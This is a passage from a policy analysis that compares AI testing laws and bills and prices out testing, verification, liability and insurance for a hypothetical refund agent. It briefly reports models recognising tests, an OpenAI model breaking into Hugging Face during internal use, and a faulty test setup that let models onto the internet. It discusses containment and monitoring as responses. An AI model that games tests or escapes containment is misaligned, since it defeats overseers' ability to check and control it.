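California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires large developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its published framework, but it can't refuse permission for a release. If a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do, within the commitments in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

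The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws and bills that covers complete agents based on what they are used for. Its requirements for high-risk systems apply to AI systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever model they run on. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results. Field testing is optional and falls under the Act's separate rules for real-world testing.

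For most listed uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance. It must not put a non-compliant system on the market, but nobody outside the company has to agree with its assessment first.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are separate and already apply.

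| Proposal or law | What it covers | Who tests | After a failed test | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency limits (Boddy and Joseph) | Agents | Not specified | No release | None |
| Approval regulation (*Certified Safe*) | Models | The developer, with checks by the regulator | No release | None specified |
| Validated deployment (Singapore Consensus) | Agents | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | No legal effect | Realistic tests, but not necessarily with real users |
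| Federal hacking tests | Models | Companies take part voluntarily | No legal effect | None |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Outside auditors | No legal effect | None among the announced deadlines |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Corrective action, with government intervention in emergencies | Only if a verifier chooses one |
| MONITOR Act | Models | Independent verifiers | No release | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |
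| SAFE AI Act | Models, and liability for what they do | Government evaluators | The government can block release | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |
| SB 53 | Models | The developer | The developer decides | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Agents and other systems in listed uses | Usually the provider | No release until the provider fixes the system | Optional |

The regimes with independent testers mostly cover models, while the one binding law that covers complete agents, the EU's, mostly lets providers test their own. Neither generally covers an agent that works outside the EU law's listed uses.

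### What the refund agent's developer would have to do

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written in July, and the shop's supplier counted as a very large developer. The supplier would have to:

1. publish a framework with the thresholds it uses to recognise catastrophic capabilities
2. assess each frontier model against them before deciding whether to release it or use it internally
3. hire an auditor each year, with no financial ties in either direction, to check that it followed the framework
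4. have a licensed verifier assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The shop would not have to do anything, because it trains no frontier model and spends far less than $1 billion on AI. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) likewise reports that a June draft focused on developers and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope.

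The supplier's tests wouldn't help the shop much either. With a cap of $3,000 a day at each shop, a fraud would have to use up the full daily limit at more than 333,000 shops at once to cause $1 billion in damage. Disclosing one customer's address to a violent former partner would also fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A verifier could therefore fulfill all its duties without checking how the agent handles refunds.

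The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably reach the agent only if it also decided which customers may pay in instalments, and then from December 2027. A shop that built the agent on a rented model and used it under its own name would be the provider, and would have to:

1. list the foreseeable risks, such as wrongly refusing credit to people from one district, and reduce them
2. choose a metric and a threshold, then test the agent against them
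3. make the agent keep logs, and enable a person to oversee and stop it
4. document all this, assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the system
5. monitor the agent after release and report serious incidents.

If the shop set a threshold of one wrong refusal in 100 decisions, it could meet the threshold by testing 300 independent decisions and finding no wrong refusals. Under the Act, the provider chooses the threshold, which must be "appropriate" for the system's purpose. If the shop chose one in 10, it would need only 30 such decisions, and no outsider would have to approve that choice before release. The shop could also run a field test to find out how real applicants respond, if it followed the Act's rules for real-world tests.

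If the shop bought the finished agent instead, the seller would be the provider and would do most of this work. The shop would still have to follow the seller's instructions, supervise the agent and assess how its credit decisions might affect people's fundamental rights.

### Who pays for tests, and who waits

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly because it expected small companies to suffer most. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up may have to pay them before it has sold anything. Industry critics also attacked the June forerunner of FRONTIER for its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

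Representative Scott Franklin, one of FRONTIER's original sponsors, replies that the bill focuses on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Belfield argues more generally that only companies with huge resources can train models above a high computing threshold, so compliance costs are a small part of what they already spend.

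That answers the objection for models but not for agents. Thousands of small firms can build an agent on a rented model, and the full trial, priced earlier at $1.71 million, would ruin many of them. A rule for agents would have to vary with the harm the agent could do, so that a shop with low caps and no access to addresses could pass with a test of a few thousand claims. Suppliers could also spread the cost of shared tests over many shops.

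Another objection is that testing delays the benefits of good products. Economists have long made this objection to drug regulation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that Congress's 1962 requirement to prove a drug's effectiveness had harmed patients more than it helped them because it kept useful drugs off the market.

If the agent saves $3 in staff time on each claim and the shop handles 20,000 claims a month, a three-month trial on one claim in twenty would forgo about $171,000 in savings. At full volume over the same three months, an agent that paid the wrong person once in 500 claims would make about 120 wrong payments, which would cost at most $24,000. The long trial makes sense only because the agent could also disclose addresses, or because nobody yet knows whether its error rate is far worse than one in 500.

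*Certified Safe* proposes shortening the wait by having the regulator and the developer agree on requirements while the model is still in training, so that tests can begin as soon as it is finished. Belfield expected each company to train a frontier model only once or twice a year, which would leave time for a careful review. Developers now release several models a year, so a regulator would need a faster procedure for small changes to avoid the delays that critics fear.

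Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE, argues in the statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office that developers should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. A limited release is consistent with that, and it lets some customers benefit while the evidence accumulates.

### Whether a pass would mislead people

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. His criticism also applies to most current American bills. A customer who hears that the government has approved the shop's model may assume that somebody has also checked how it handles refunds.

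A pass can be misleading even for the tested model, because the model may have recognised the test or the testers may have missed a way of attacking it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, responds that lawmakers should not write any single test method into law. He favours a competitive market of verifiers who keep improving their methods and are accountable for what happens afterwards. Under the July text of FRONTIER, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

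Competition could also have the opposite effect, because developers who can choose their verifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. The bill would reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. But because catastrophes are rare, the threat of losing a licence is weaker. If a model that should have failed had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a verifier that wrongly passed it would have about a 90% chance of getting through the next five years without one. A regulator would catch more bad verifiers by testing them with models that have planted faults than by waiting for a catastrophe.

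The most direct remedy is to narrow the certificate by stating its scope and an expiry date. A certificate marked "Passed tests of hacking ability in August 2026" is less reassuring than one marked "approved", but people are less likely to misread it.

### Harm before release

A test before release comes too late if the model does damage inside the company first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders, which many other groups also signed. The signatories asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

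The July text of the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, no deployment had taken place when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, or when Irregular's faulty test setup let other models onto the internet.

The bill would partly address such cases. A developer would have to cover in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. One supporter, a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team quoted by Capitol Releases, expects outside evaluation to give "actual insight" into what developers do with models internally. But the developer would still write the rules for its own test environments, as it did in the summer of 2026.

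Other proposals would require permission or tests earlier. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training. It names unauthorised internal use as one of its main enforcement problems, since a company can run a model on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. SAFE would require tests before internal use and place government evaluators inside companies, where they might notice such use. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also supported independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea similar to the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe.

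Even with an earlier gate, testing carries risk, because testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe. Any gate therefore also needs containment rules, such as no internet access by default and monitoring that can stop a test. Checking whether testers follow these rules is also cheaper and easier than checking a verdict on the model.

### Liability and insurance instead of tests

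Some legal scholars would rely more on making developers pay for the harm their agents cause after release. Developers would then have a reason to run any test worth its cost, and no regulator would need to design the tests. Boddy and Joseph cite several proposals to regulate AI through insurance, note that car insurers pushed for airbags, and would combine insurance with required tests. SAFE would also add liability to its system of evaluations.

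Insurance might create more demand for testing than a mandate would. Suppose an insurer charges the shop for the highest rate of wrong payments consistent with the evidence. After the small trial of 550 clean claims, that rate is about one in 180, or roughly $260,000 a year at full volume and $200 a payment. After 3,000 clean claims, it is one in 1,000, or $48,000 a year. The larger trial would save the shop more than $200,000 a year, so the shop would run it even if no law required it. Real insurers don't price so mechanically, but they do charge more when they have less information about a risk.

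This works well for wrong payments, which are frequent, small and easy to count, but badly when victims never learn that an agent harmed them, because they can't claim. It also fails for the largest harms, because a company that causes $500 billion in damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid, and insurers have no record of such losses to base a premium on. Testing before release is hardest to replace for those two kinds of harm.

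Liability also needs a rule about who pays. Under SAFE, a stranger whose address the refund agent disclosed might be able to sue the model's developer, if a court accepted that the disclosure was an unintended action of the model. The developer would answer that the shop gave the agent access to the addresses. The court would then decide the case from both companies' logs and test records, so even a liability regime would give the shop a reason to test the complete agent and keep the results.
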